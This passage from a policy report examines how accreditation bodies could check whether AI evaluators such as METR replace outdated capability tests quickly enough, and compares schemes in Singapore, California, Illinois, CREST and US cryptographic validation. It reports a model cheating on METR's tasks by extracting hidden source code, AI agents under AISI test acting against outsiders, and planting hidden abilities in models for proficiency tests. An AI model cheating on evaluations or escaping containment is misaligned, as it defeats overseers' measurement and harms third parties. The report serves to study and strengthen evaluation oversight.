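A flexible scope lets an evaluator replace a hacking test that has become too easy, but the evaluator still has to notice the problem and do the work. An evaluator could hold a flexible scope for four years and run the same 60 challenges throughout without exceeding its limits. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to monitor the validity of its results, for instance by retesting items it has kept, but sets no limit on how long the laboratory may take to replace a method that has failed.

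*Adaptive capacity* is an evaluator's ability to notice that a method has stopped working and to replace and revalidate it in time. To attest this capacity, an accreditation body would have to be satisfied that the evaluator finds its own failing methods and repairs them quickly enough for a field where methods last months, not just that the evaluator is allowed to change its methods.

### Repair time

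"Quickly enough" needs a number. An evaluator's *repair time* runs from the moment a method goes out of date to the moment the evaluator puts a validated replacement into use. Suppose that a method works for *m* months on average and that repairs take *r* months on average. Each method then accounts for *m* + *r* months, and the evaluator spends *r* of them with an outdated method. Over many methods, the share of time out of date is:

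r/(m + r)

The formula for the share of time an evaluator is out of date uses only the average life of its methods and the average repair time, not the interval between assessments. If methods last four months and repairs take one, the evaluator is out of date 20% of the time, whether assessors come every year or every five. The result is also the same whether methods fail at random or all wear out at the same age.

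| Mean life of a method | Repair in 1 month | Repair in 3 months | Repair in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20% | 43% | 60% |
| 14 months | 7% | 18% | 30% |
| 60 months | 2% | 5% | 9% |

To be out of date no more than a tenth of the time, an evaluator would have to keep its repair time to a ninth of the method's life. That is about two weeks for a method that lasts four months and nearly seven weeks for one that lasts 14 months.

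The formula assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. Suppose instead that it misses one in five, and that these go unrepaired for an average of 12 months, until an assessor finds them. If the rest are still repaired in one month, the average time out of date rises from one month to 3.2. For methods that last four months before failing, the share of time out of date rises from 20% to 44%. The interval between the accreditation body's assessments matters again, because the assessors are the only people who might catch what the evaluator missed. If they miss it too, the method stays out of date.

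The formula also treats all out-of-date time as equally bad. An evaluator that withdraws a claim on the day it discovers a problem misleads nobody afterwards, even if the replacement takes a year. Detection time therefore matters most to people who rely on past reports, and replacement time to those who want to know about the newest model. An accreditation body should record detection time and replacement time separately.

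It would have little data on either. If a method lasts 14 months and takes one month to repair, it fails about three times in a four-year accreditation cycle. Three repairs are enough to identify a very poor evaluator, but hardly enough to tell a good one from an average one.

### Evidence an assessor could ask for

The easiest evidence to collect is a log of method changes. A useful entry would record when someone first suspected the method and why, when the replacement went into use, and how both methods performed on the same models. An evaluator could write the entries afterwards, so an assessor should compare them with the dated history in the evaluator's software repositories. Even an honest log can mislead, because twenty changes in a year may mean that the evaluator is alert or that its original methods were poor, and an empty log may mean that nobody looked for problems.

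The time an evaluator takes to revalidate its method after a model's release is harder to manipulate, since the developer sets the release date. For each major release, the assessor would count the days until the evaluator had evidence that its tasks could still measure the new model. An evaluator could shorten the count by validating less thoroughly or by leaving out difficult models. METR openly skips some releases because its capacity is limited, and its tracker at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon. The assessor should therefore take the list of models from a source other than the evaluator, such as Epoch AI's record of leading models. The developer may also cause a long delay by giving access late.

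Unannounced proficiency tests would be better evidence than either, because they would show how evaluators respond to something new. The organizer would give several evaluators the same unfamiliar model and the same deadline, without advance notice of the model or the date. Open-weight models would suit this well because every evaluator can download them on the day of release without the developer's cooperation.

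Nobody knows how good a new model really is at hacking, so there is no known right answer to grade evaluators against, as there is when the organizer of a water test adds a measured amount of lead to the sample. Agreement among evaluators doesn't show that they are right, because they may all be using the same outdated scaffold. An organizer could instead train a model to have a particular hidden ability and check who finds it, although a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Evaluators could also cheat a little by giving the exercise their best staff and an unusually large budget.

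The international network's joint testing exercises are not proficiency tests in this sense, because the institutes divided the work instead of each measuring the same model separately. Adan and colleagues describe one role as "execution without design", in which an institute runs tests that others designed. An institute could do this perfectly without showing that it can replace a method.

An accreditation body could also ask a second team to take a model that the evaluator has already tested and try to elicit stronger performance from it. A large gap would suggest that the first evaluator's elicitation was weak, much as OpenAI's own settings tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3. But a second team that starts six months later can use newer techniques, so the delay would explain some of the gap. The accreditation body should choose the second team, since an evaluator might choose a weak one. Model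 retirement also limits this check. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

Published corrections are the most ambiguous evidence of an evaluator's ability to adapt. An evaluator that never publishes one looks reliable to a casual reader. If accreditation bodies treat corrections as failings, evaluators will have a reason to hide them, and if they reward corrections, evaluators can publish trivial ones. Accreditation bodies would learn more by asking how large each error was, how long it had lasted and who found it.

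### METR's record

METR holds no known accreditation, but it is the best public case for trying out this list because it publishes its analysis code, much of its data and the changes to its methods.

By November 2025, METR (2025) knew that frontier models could complete many of its tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, and it was building longer ones. On 29 January 2026 it released a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170, after adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or shortcuts that models could exploit. Among the models it retested, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR also compared its old and new testing software on the same tasks and found that GPT-4o and o3 had done slightly better with the old one, a result that an evaluator inventing a log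 entry would be unlikely to include.

The revision was weakest on tasks that take people eight hours or more, which distinguish the strongest models from one another. It raised the number of these tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the others.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". It also announced the failure of an unrelated method, a randomized trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers had declined to take part, or had held back work, because they expected AI to speed it up. Others were running several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR found these problems, which no score would have revealed, by paying attention to how its participants behaved, and began looking for alternatives.

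The March 2026 correction fixed a statistical mistake. METR models the chance that an AI model completes a task as σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. The software contained a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long for strong models. METR (2026) removed the penalty on 3 March, and recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%.

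The mistake had probably been there since METR introduced the method in March 2025. If so, it lasted about a year, and the repair-time formula leaves out this kind of failure. Once METR knew, it responded well, looking for other weak points and publishing what it found, some of it unflattering. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened its curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A measure that goes down when performance improves is near the edge of its useful range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for the same model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

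On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

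| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. METR, an independent evaluator, had recognized that its method was failing but had no replacement ready, so it relied partly on the developer's evidence.

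The next major extension appears to have come on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

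These dates give a rough estimate of METR's repair time. The enlarged suite lasted 99 days, from 29 January to the notice of 8 May, and the extension followed 196 days later. By the formula, METR's method for the strongest models was out of date for about two-thirds of that period. This is a single case, and the starting point is debatable because METR had noticed the saturation earlier. The suite also remained usable for weaker models throughout. The earlier repair seems to have been faster, with only two or three months between METR's November report and the January revision. The tasks added in January already existed and only had to pass METR's quality checks, whereas the later extension required METR to create much longer tasks.

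METR is good at noticing when its methods are failing, and it says so publicly, but on the evidence from 2026 it replaces them too slowly to keep up with the strongest models. An accreditation body could reasonably attest that METR can measure time horizons up to about 16 hours and recognize that limit, but it would struggle to attest that METR replaces its methods in time.

Longer tasks would let the method measure more capable models but would not stop models from cheating. METR has been moving toward tasks that people must judge, which probably depends on a new measurement principle. If so, this change, the most important adaptation METR has made, would fall outside a flexible scope for automatically scored tasks, and METR would need a new assessment before reporting the results as accredited.

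Any measure of repair time would miss some possible flaws, because critics believe they were there from the start. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the small, biased sample of people who provided the human times and to the tasks, which METR itself acknowledges are unrealistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a large gap between benchmark horizons and real research in internal data from OpenAI and Google, though he credits METR with trying to improve.

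Outsiders have also reanalysed METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts. METR's own checks in March had mostly lowered recent horizons. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

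An assessor should count this scrutiny in METR's favor, since it was possible only because METR had released so much data. An evaluator that kept its data private would attract far less criticism.

### Could assessors judge it?

Assessors' knowledge goes out of date just as evaluators' does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, called deep technical knowledge of AI and expertise in a field such as biosecurity "a rare combination" in its 2025 report on third-party assessments.

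Assessors can judge much of the evidence without current knowledge of the field. They can compare the date of an outside complaint with the date in the evaluator's log without having built a scaffold. The penalty in METR's software had nothing to do with frontier AI, and any competent statistician could have questioned it. Judging whether a new set of hacking tasks is valid does require current expertise. Accreditation bodies could borrow working evaluators for this part, but competitors would then be inspecting one another. Borrowed experts would also tend to overlook the same problems as the rest of the field, as AISI's internet access in the summer of 2026 illustrates. A proficiency test with a planted ability would help, because the organizer knows the answer even if the experts share a mistaken view.

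Critics of process checks also have a more practical worry, that the checks turn into paperwork. An evaluator that must review its methods every quarter can file a form each time saying that it found no problems. Dates and test scores are harder to reduce to a form, but they can create bad incentives. If accreditation depends on a short repair time, the evaluator has a reason to delay admitting each failure, since the clock would start when it does. It may also replace methods that still work in order to look active, which would make new results harder to compare with old ones. Starting the clock from an outside event, such as a model's release or a second team's higher score, would remove most of the incentive to delay. Assessors would still have to ask why each change of method was necessary.

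Accrediting an evaluator's ability to adapt does not show that any one of its results is correct. Anyone who took accreditation as support for METR's figure of 11.3 hours would have been badly misled.

But ordinary accreditation does not guarantee individual results either. Accrediting an evaluator's ability to adapt could give readers a reason to expect that it will tell them when a number is unreliable, as METR did. This also depends on the evaluator being free to speak. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its June report and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An assessor would therefore have to examine the evaluator's contract with the developer as well as its methods.

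### Access to the models

An evaluator cannot adapt its methods to a model it has barely seen. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
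| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading outputs, including from versions without safety training | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus further training of the model and the probabilities it gives to each possible next token | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to the model's internal states | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats them as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get much less, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests, so they use whatever they already have.

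Even 20 business days would leave little time to adapt. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its existing tasks on a new model and check the results. An evaluator with four weeks would then have two or three left, which might be enough to repair a scaffold but not to build a set of day-long tasks and time people on them.

The objection about access is slightly too strong, because evaluators can do most of the slow work between releases, using models that are already public. METR learned from testing public models that its suite was running out of long enough tasks, and early access would not have produced longer ones sooner. Early access matters more in the last stage, when the evaluator has to find out how the new model responds to different tools and prompts. Depth of access also matters, because a model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous task, and the evaluator may mistake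 the refusal for inability.

Developers decide on access. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes them engaging outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and recommends sharing only the minimum information necessary. The Forum's members have legitimate reasons for caution, since an evaluator could leak secrets or details of weaknesses in the safeguards. But an evaluator cannot promise an accreditation body much about its repair time if that time depends on the developer's timetable.

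METR's work at Anthropic is the most generous access arrangement so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. This let METR examine the pace of Anthropic's own research, which no task suite could measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Infobae adds that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public report. The access helped METR adapt, but the removals left outsiders less able to check how well it had done so. An assessor would presumably need Anthropic's permission to see the missing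 evidence.

METR, a 30-person nonprofit according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, also relies on developers' free computing credits. Adan and colleagues say such credits give an evaluator only partial control over its own infrastructure, because the provider can withdraw them. They also treat the ability to continue testing across model releases as part of independence. An assessor could ask how many months of testing the evaluator could pay for if the credits stopped.

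An accreditation body cannot force a developer to grant access, but it could write a minimum level of access into the evaluator's scope, such as AL2 for any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An evaluator that received less could still publish its results, but would have to mark them as outside its accreditation, and readers would learn that the developer had withheld something. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, so the requirement would not be unrealistic. They also expect their levels to need adjusting as practices change, so the accreditation body would have to keep this part of the scope up to date too.

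## Shorter validity, event-triggered reassessment and the first AI schemes

An accreditation body that doubts whether an evaluator will fix its methods in time can check the evaluator more often, or after events such as a major model release. Governments and industry bodies have begun to set short intervals in the first schemes for AI testers and auditors. Some of these schemes reassess the tester's competence, while others only have the tester assess the developer again, which does much less to keep the tester up to date.

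### Singapore's 12-month accreditation

The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced a scheme for accrediting AI testing firms on 18 May 2026. Under the rules in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts 12 months, after which firms must apply for renewal to keep it. The foundation had launched the programme and accredited a first batch of firms by 2 August, but it didn't name them in its launch notice. The firms that The Straits Times listed in May, including Ernst & Young, PwC, Resaro and Advai, had only expressed early interest.

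Applicants have to pass a technical assessment and a company assessment. In the technical assessment, the foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit, which covers five key risks in applications built on language models and the tests suited to each. The company assessment covers track record, finances, operational readiness and commitment to doing business in Singapore.

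Renewal requires a firm to show that it is still competent in a changing market, and lets the foundation apply any criteria it has adopted since the last assessment. New criteria would therefore reach every accredited firm within a year, without a separate transition period. The rules describe no checks between accreditation and renewal, and don't state whether renewal repeats the full assessment. If it does, every accredited testing service would be assessed once a year, whereas UKAS's general rules guarantee an assessment of a particular test only once every four years.

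The foundation warns buyers that an assessment captures the agreed scope "as at the time of evaluation" and does not cover later changes and updates. This probably refers to changes in the AI system under test, because the same list of warnings excludes emergent risks, differences in deployment and problems that arise when a system connects to other products. It could instead mean changes to the firm's own tests, in which case a firm that rewrote its attack prompts in the third month would be using unassessed methods until renewal.

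The programme accredits companies that test generative-AI applications, such as a bank's chatbot. Their work overlaps with frontier evaluation in one area, testing safeguards, since accredited firms may try to trick a chatbot into writing malware. But the published criteria don't mention dangerous-capability tests, and a firm could meet them without having built a scaffold for an agent. Accreditation is therefore no evidence that a firm could test whether a new model can break into a company's network.

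Every firm in the first batch will need renewal around the middle of 2027. The foundation charges no application or accreditation fees, so it will presumably have to pay for those renewals while it assesses new applicants.

### What SB 813 fixes and what it leaves open

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, leaves most of its detail to the state's Government Operations Agency. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations, but sets no date for the first designations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary, and the chaptered text does not require any developer to hire a designated organization.

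| Provision | Effect on an organization's methods |
|---|---|
| An applicant must list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use | Fixes a starting list |
| A designated organization must report every year on its methodologies and on changes to the information in its application | Lets the agency learn of changes after they happen |
| The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them to reflect technological developments | Lets the criteria change, but sets no interval |
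| The agency must have procedures for suspending or terminating a designation | Does not name outdated methods as a ground |
| Length of a designation | No term |

The text leaves unclear whether an organization must wait for approval before it uses a benchmark that wasn't in its application. If the agency allows immediate use, designation will work much like a flexible scope, but without the proof that EA requires of a laboratory's process for developing methods. If the agency treats the application's list of benchmarks as exhaustive, designation will work like a fixed scope, and the agency will need a procedure for extending it.

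The yearly report is a weak check. An organization can't submit its first report until at least 12 months after designation, so the agency might not learn until then about a change in methods made in the second month. An organization that kept using a saturated benchmark would have no change to report. The agency could correct this by also asking when the organization last showed that each method worked on a current model.

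The grounds for suspension that the agency must consider include conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, failure to adhere to appropriate standards, and conduct that reasonably calls an organization's competence into question. Persistent use of outdated methods might fall under the last two, but someone would have to bring it to the agency's attention. The designation has no expiry date to force a reassessment, though the agency may be able to add one in its own rules, since the law doesn't forbid it.

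If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A judge or jury might hear about that audit years after the auditor's methods stopped working.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois also chose a yearly interval, but applied it to developers. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the governor signed SB 315 in July, and it covers models from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says a large developer must hire an independent third party for an annual audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

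Skadden describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act and the developer's internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) ties it to the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have no financial conflicts and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

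The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But a yearly audit of the developer doesn't reassess the auditor, who could use the same outdated tools each year. The developer also hires the auditor, so it is the first to judge whether the auditor is competent.

Much of the audit may not need the newest methods. To check whether a developer followed its own written procedures, an auditor reviews records and decisions, and the skills for doing so go out of date slowly. Judging whether the developer's capability tests were good enough to support its decisions does require current expertise. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the law would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations". Accreditation would show which auditors were qualified to make such judgments, but it would not make the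 judgments less subjective.

An annual audit might also cover several models from a single developer, including some it has already replaced. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart in 2026.

### How quickly CREST added a module

CREST, the cybersecurity industry body that accredits penetration testers for their use of AI, moved much faster than any of these governments. It published a report on AI in penetration testing and a set of principles in March 2026, and a charter in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that CREST opened the accreditation module on 28 July. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, wanted to launch quickly because he thought the accreditation would mean less if members had to wait a few more months for it. By 3 September, 37 days after opening the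 module, CREST had accredited ten firms (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

Part of the explanation is that CREST built the module on top of its existing accreditation for penetration testing, so assessors could concentrate on a firm's use of AI without first assessing its general competence. CREST's complaints and disciplinary processes also cover the module, so a client's complaint can prompt action between assessments.

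Its subject matter was probably easier too. Solusec (2026), a security consultancy in the first group, describes the assessment as covering how a firm governs its AI, protects client data and keeps a qualified person in charge of the work. It doesn't cover whether the firm can test an AI model or whether its AI tools find more weaknesses than a person would, so a firm could pass by using an outdated AI tool responsibly.

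An accreditation body for AI evaluators could copy the structure by accrediting an evaluator's general laboratory practice for several years and adding short-lived modules for particular kinds of test, such as cyber ranges or written biology questions. If one kind of test stopped working, the body could withdraw only that module. But the first such module would take much longer than 37 days, because nobody has agreed on criteria for dangerous-capability tests and few evaluators, if any, have a base accreditation to build on.

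### Cryptographic modules and the queue for review

Cryptographic validation in the United States is an example of a scheme that requires more reviews than its reviewers can complete. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST helps run, checks modules against a federal standard, now FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the program's reviewers then examine the laboratory's report (NIST, 2016).

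The program validates products, so it is closer to certification than to the accreditation of evaluators. The comparison is still useful because reviewers must assess each new module before the vendor can claim validation. An accreditation body would be in the same position if it had to reassess every evaluator after every major model release.

The program began accepting modules for review under FIPS 140-3 in 2022. Only 19 had completed validation by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* (2024). That month, the program announced interim certificates to reduce the queue. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) explains that the program reviewed these modules less rigorously and made the certificates valid for two years instead of five. The program shortened validity because it had too few reviewers, and this postponed some of the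 work, since interim certificates issued in June 2024 would have run out in June 2026.

Interim certificates did not solve the problem quickly. Lawlor (2025), in a conference presentation, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the program had about 15 people. He reported that the 2024 measures had not significantly shortened waiting times. The program planned to review some simpler modules less broadly and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026.

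It seems to have come close. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), updated on 26 November, has 181 modules, nearly a quarter fewer than in September 2025. Only 13 of the modules shown were waiting for a review to begin, and nine had waited less than a month. The other four, all from SK hynix companies, had waited since 2025, possibly because a review can't start until the laboratory has paid a fee. About 70 modules were under review, the longest since 30 July. The wait of close to two years reported in ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* no longer fits these figures.

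Validation can still take a long time after the queue has cleared. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May. Six months later, NIST's list still showed it in the stage where the program and the laboratory resolve comments. Developers sometimes release modules before validation. Version 1.26 of the Go programming language shipped with a new cryptographic module that had not yet entered the queue, and Geomys, which is taking the module through validation, reported that another certificate was holding up the module's submission.

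Automation has helped with algorithm testing, which NIST does through a protocol in which software supplies inputs and checks the answers. SafeLogic and Geomys both obtained an algorithm certificate before the main review. NIST is now trying to automate more of the module review. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* (2026) reports that NIST has finalized one paper on the project and published a draft status report, and that a demonstration server went live in 2025.

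Algorithms are easy to test automatically because every input has a known correct output. An accreditation body could automate a few similar checks on evaluators, for example by sending an evaluator's grading software a set of answers that experts had already scored. People would still have to judge whether a set of hacking tasks is hard enough to reveal a new model's limits, because that question has no known correct answer.

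### Assessor days at three intervals

No accreditation body has published the number of assessor days it would need for a frontier evaluator, so an estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose that a full visit to an evaluator that tests models for hacking ability and knowledge of biology takes seven assessor days. A lead assessor spends three of them on preparation, the management system and the report, and technical experts spend two on each kind of test. Suppose also that a country has 20 such evaluators and that each technical expert can spare ten days a year from another job.

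The last column uses the earlier example of outdated methods, in which a method lasts 14 months on average and nobody updates it between visits.

| Interval between full visits | Assessor days per evaluator per year | Expert days per evaluator per year | Experts needed for 20 evaluators | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 52% |
| 12 months | 7 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
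| 3 months | 28 | 16 | 32 | 10% |

Moving from visits every two years to yearly visits takes 3.5 extra days per evaluator and cuts the share of time an evaluator is out of date by 19 percentage points, or about five points per extra day. Moving from yearly to quarterly visits takes 21 extra days and cuts that share by 23 points, or about one point per extra day. If methods last only four months, moving to quarterly visits cuts it by nearly two points per extra day, but the evaluator would still be out of date 30% of the time.

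Thirty-two experts may be hard to find, because few people have both current knowledge of frontier evaluation and no conflict of interest with the evaluators they would visit. An accreditation body that couldn't find them would have to choose, as the cryptographic program did, between a queue and a less rigorous review.

Full visits every three months would also waste effort, since an evaluator's training procedures and record-keeping hardly change in that time. Brundage and colleagues recommend basing the frequency of each check on how fast its subject changes. For audits of developers, they suggest assessing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring a system's day-to-day behavior automatically.

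An accreditation body could do something similar with one full visit and three short remote checks a year, each check limited to the evaluator's evidence that its methods still work on current models. If each remote check took one expert day and half a day of the lead assessor's time, the total would be 11.5 assessor days a year instead of 28. Experts would spend seven days a year on each evaluator, so 14 experts could serve 20 evaluators. The remote checks would probably miss some failures that a full visit would find. They would also save little if the evaluator already tested its own methods every quarter and acted on the results.

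### Events that could trigger reassessment

A fixed reassessment schedule can't account for sudden jumps in what models can do. Accreditation bodies can already carry out extraordinary assessments, but they would need to decide in advance which events justify one.

| Event | Who would probably know first | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves more than half of the evaluator's hardest tasks | The evaluator | The task set |
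| Someone else gets a much higher score from a model the evaluator has tested | The developer or a rival evaluator | The scaffold and elicitation |
| Test questions appear online or in training data | The evaluator or the developer | The task set and its secrecy |
| A model under test reaches outside systems | The evaluator or the victim | Containment and monitoring |

Model releases are the most obvious trigger for reassessment, but they work poorly alone. Epoch AI's index had a new leader about seven times a year, so a full visit after each would take 49 assessor days a year per evaluator, well above the number needed for quarterly visits. A more selective rule might require reassessment only when the leading score had risen seven points since the evaluator last validated its methods, about twice a year at the recent pace. But the index did not reflect the recent jump in hacking ability,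 so a trigger based on the evaluator's own tasks would fit better, though the evaluator would have to report it honestly.

A major release would also trigger reassessments of many evaluators in the same weeks. Twenty seven-day visits would take 140 assessor days, and the experts would be needed when they were busiest testing the new model themselves.

The *live certification* proposed by Brundage and colleagues avoids much of this rush. Each audit conclusion would state the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version and safety configuration, and the certification would automatically lose its status when a material change occurred, pending review. If evaluators were accredited this way, an accreditation for hacking tests could lapse for any model that solved more than half of the hardest tasks. The evaluator could still test that model and publish the result, but not as accredited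 work until it had harder tasks.

This would take effect without a visit. The disadvantage is that accredited results would disappear for the most capable models, where regulators want them most. Evaluators might also cheat by adding impossible or broken tasks so that no model ever solved half of the tasks. An assessor could guard against this by asking for evidence that people had completed them.

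Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification, including how large a change in capability should count. They also warn auditors against overreacting to changes. Financial auditors can express a threshold in money, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how much a more capable model weakens an evaluator's evidence.

Incidents are the clearest triggers because they usually have a date and a victim. An incident at one evaluator is also a reason to check the others. After AISI's agents acted against outsiders in July 2026, an accreditation body could have asked every accredited evaluator, within a week, to confirm in writing how it contained the models it tested, since others may have had the same open internet access. A written question costs much less than a visit, and it might have reached the third party behind the October incidents that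 Epoch AI reported, if that party had been accredited.

### The advantage of large firms

Frequent assessment takes a small evaluator almost as many days as a large one with the same scope. Suppose each assessor day takes two days of the evaluator's staff time for interviews, demonstrations and paperwork. Quarterly full visits would take 56 staff days a year, which is about 5% of a five-person evaluator's working time and about 0.1% of a 200-person firm's. Money can also be an obstacle. ABI Research estimates that a FIPS 140-3 validation can easily cost more than $200,000 in fees, laboratory work and consultancy, which a large vendor can spread over many more sales than a small one.

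Singapore charges no fee, which removes one obstacle. But its requirements for a track record and financial sustainability are easier for PwC to meet than for a new specialist firm, and financial strength is not evidence of testing ability.

Rules on independence may favor large firms too. Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, exceeding both limits. A large consultancy could easily stay under them, even though it may have more to gain from selling other services to the same developer. Brundage and colleagues recognize that there may be too few frontier developers for these limits to work and suggest that a higher limit may be necessary.

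They also want large professional firms to work with specialist evaluators through subcontracts or consortia, and would let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits. This would keep specialists in the market, but the large firm would probably hold the accreditation and the client relationship. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could even become a front for a subcontractor that does all the work. For AI evaluators, the accreditation body could reduce that risk by assessing whoever runs the tests.

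Long intervals can also protect established firms. A firm that earned a five-year accreditation in 2026 could display it until 2031, even if a newcomer had better methods by 2027. Regular proficiency tests on open-weight models would let the newcomer show that its methods were better, and would probably cost a small evaluator less than quarterly visits. The CREST module is mildly encouraging, since its first ten firms included Solusec, a consultancy in Shropshire, and none of the big accounting firms.

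Independent testers are in short supply even before any scheme makes entry harder. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance (measuring and vouching for the trustworthiness of AI systems). Third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market and faced many barriers. The roadmap explores ways to support a high-quality market. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

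Mandatory audits will increase demand for auditors before anyone knows whether the supply has grown. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking auditors to do the impossible encourages them to cut corners, and call for estimates of audit capacity to be published at least every quarter. Illinois's requirement begins in January 2028, which leaves about a year to find enough auditors with expertise in frontier models, and there may be too few.

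## Whether competence is still current when it is recognized abroad

Illinois would have more auditors to choose from if it accepted evaluators accredited in other countries. This would also help developers, who often release a model in many countries at once and would prefer a single evaluation. The *recognition lag* is the time between an evaluator becoming competent at a task and foreign authorities accepting its results on that task. If the lag is longer than the working life of the evaluator's method, foreign authorities will be accepting results from a method that no longer works.

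### How accreditation bodies recognize one another

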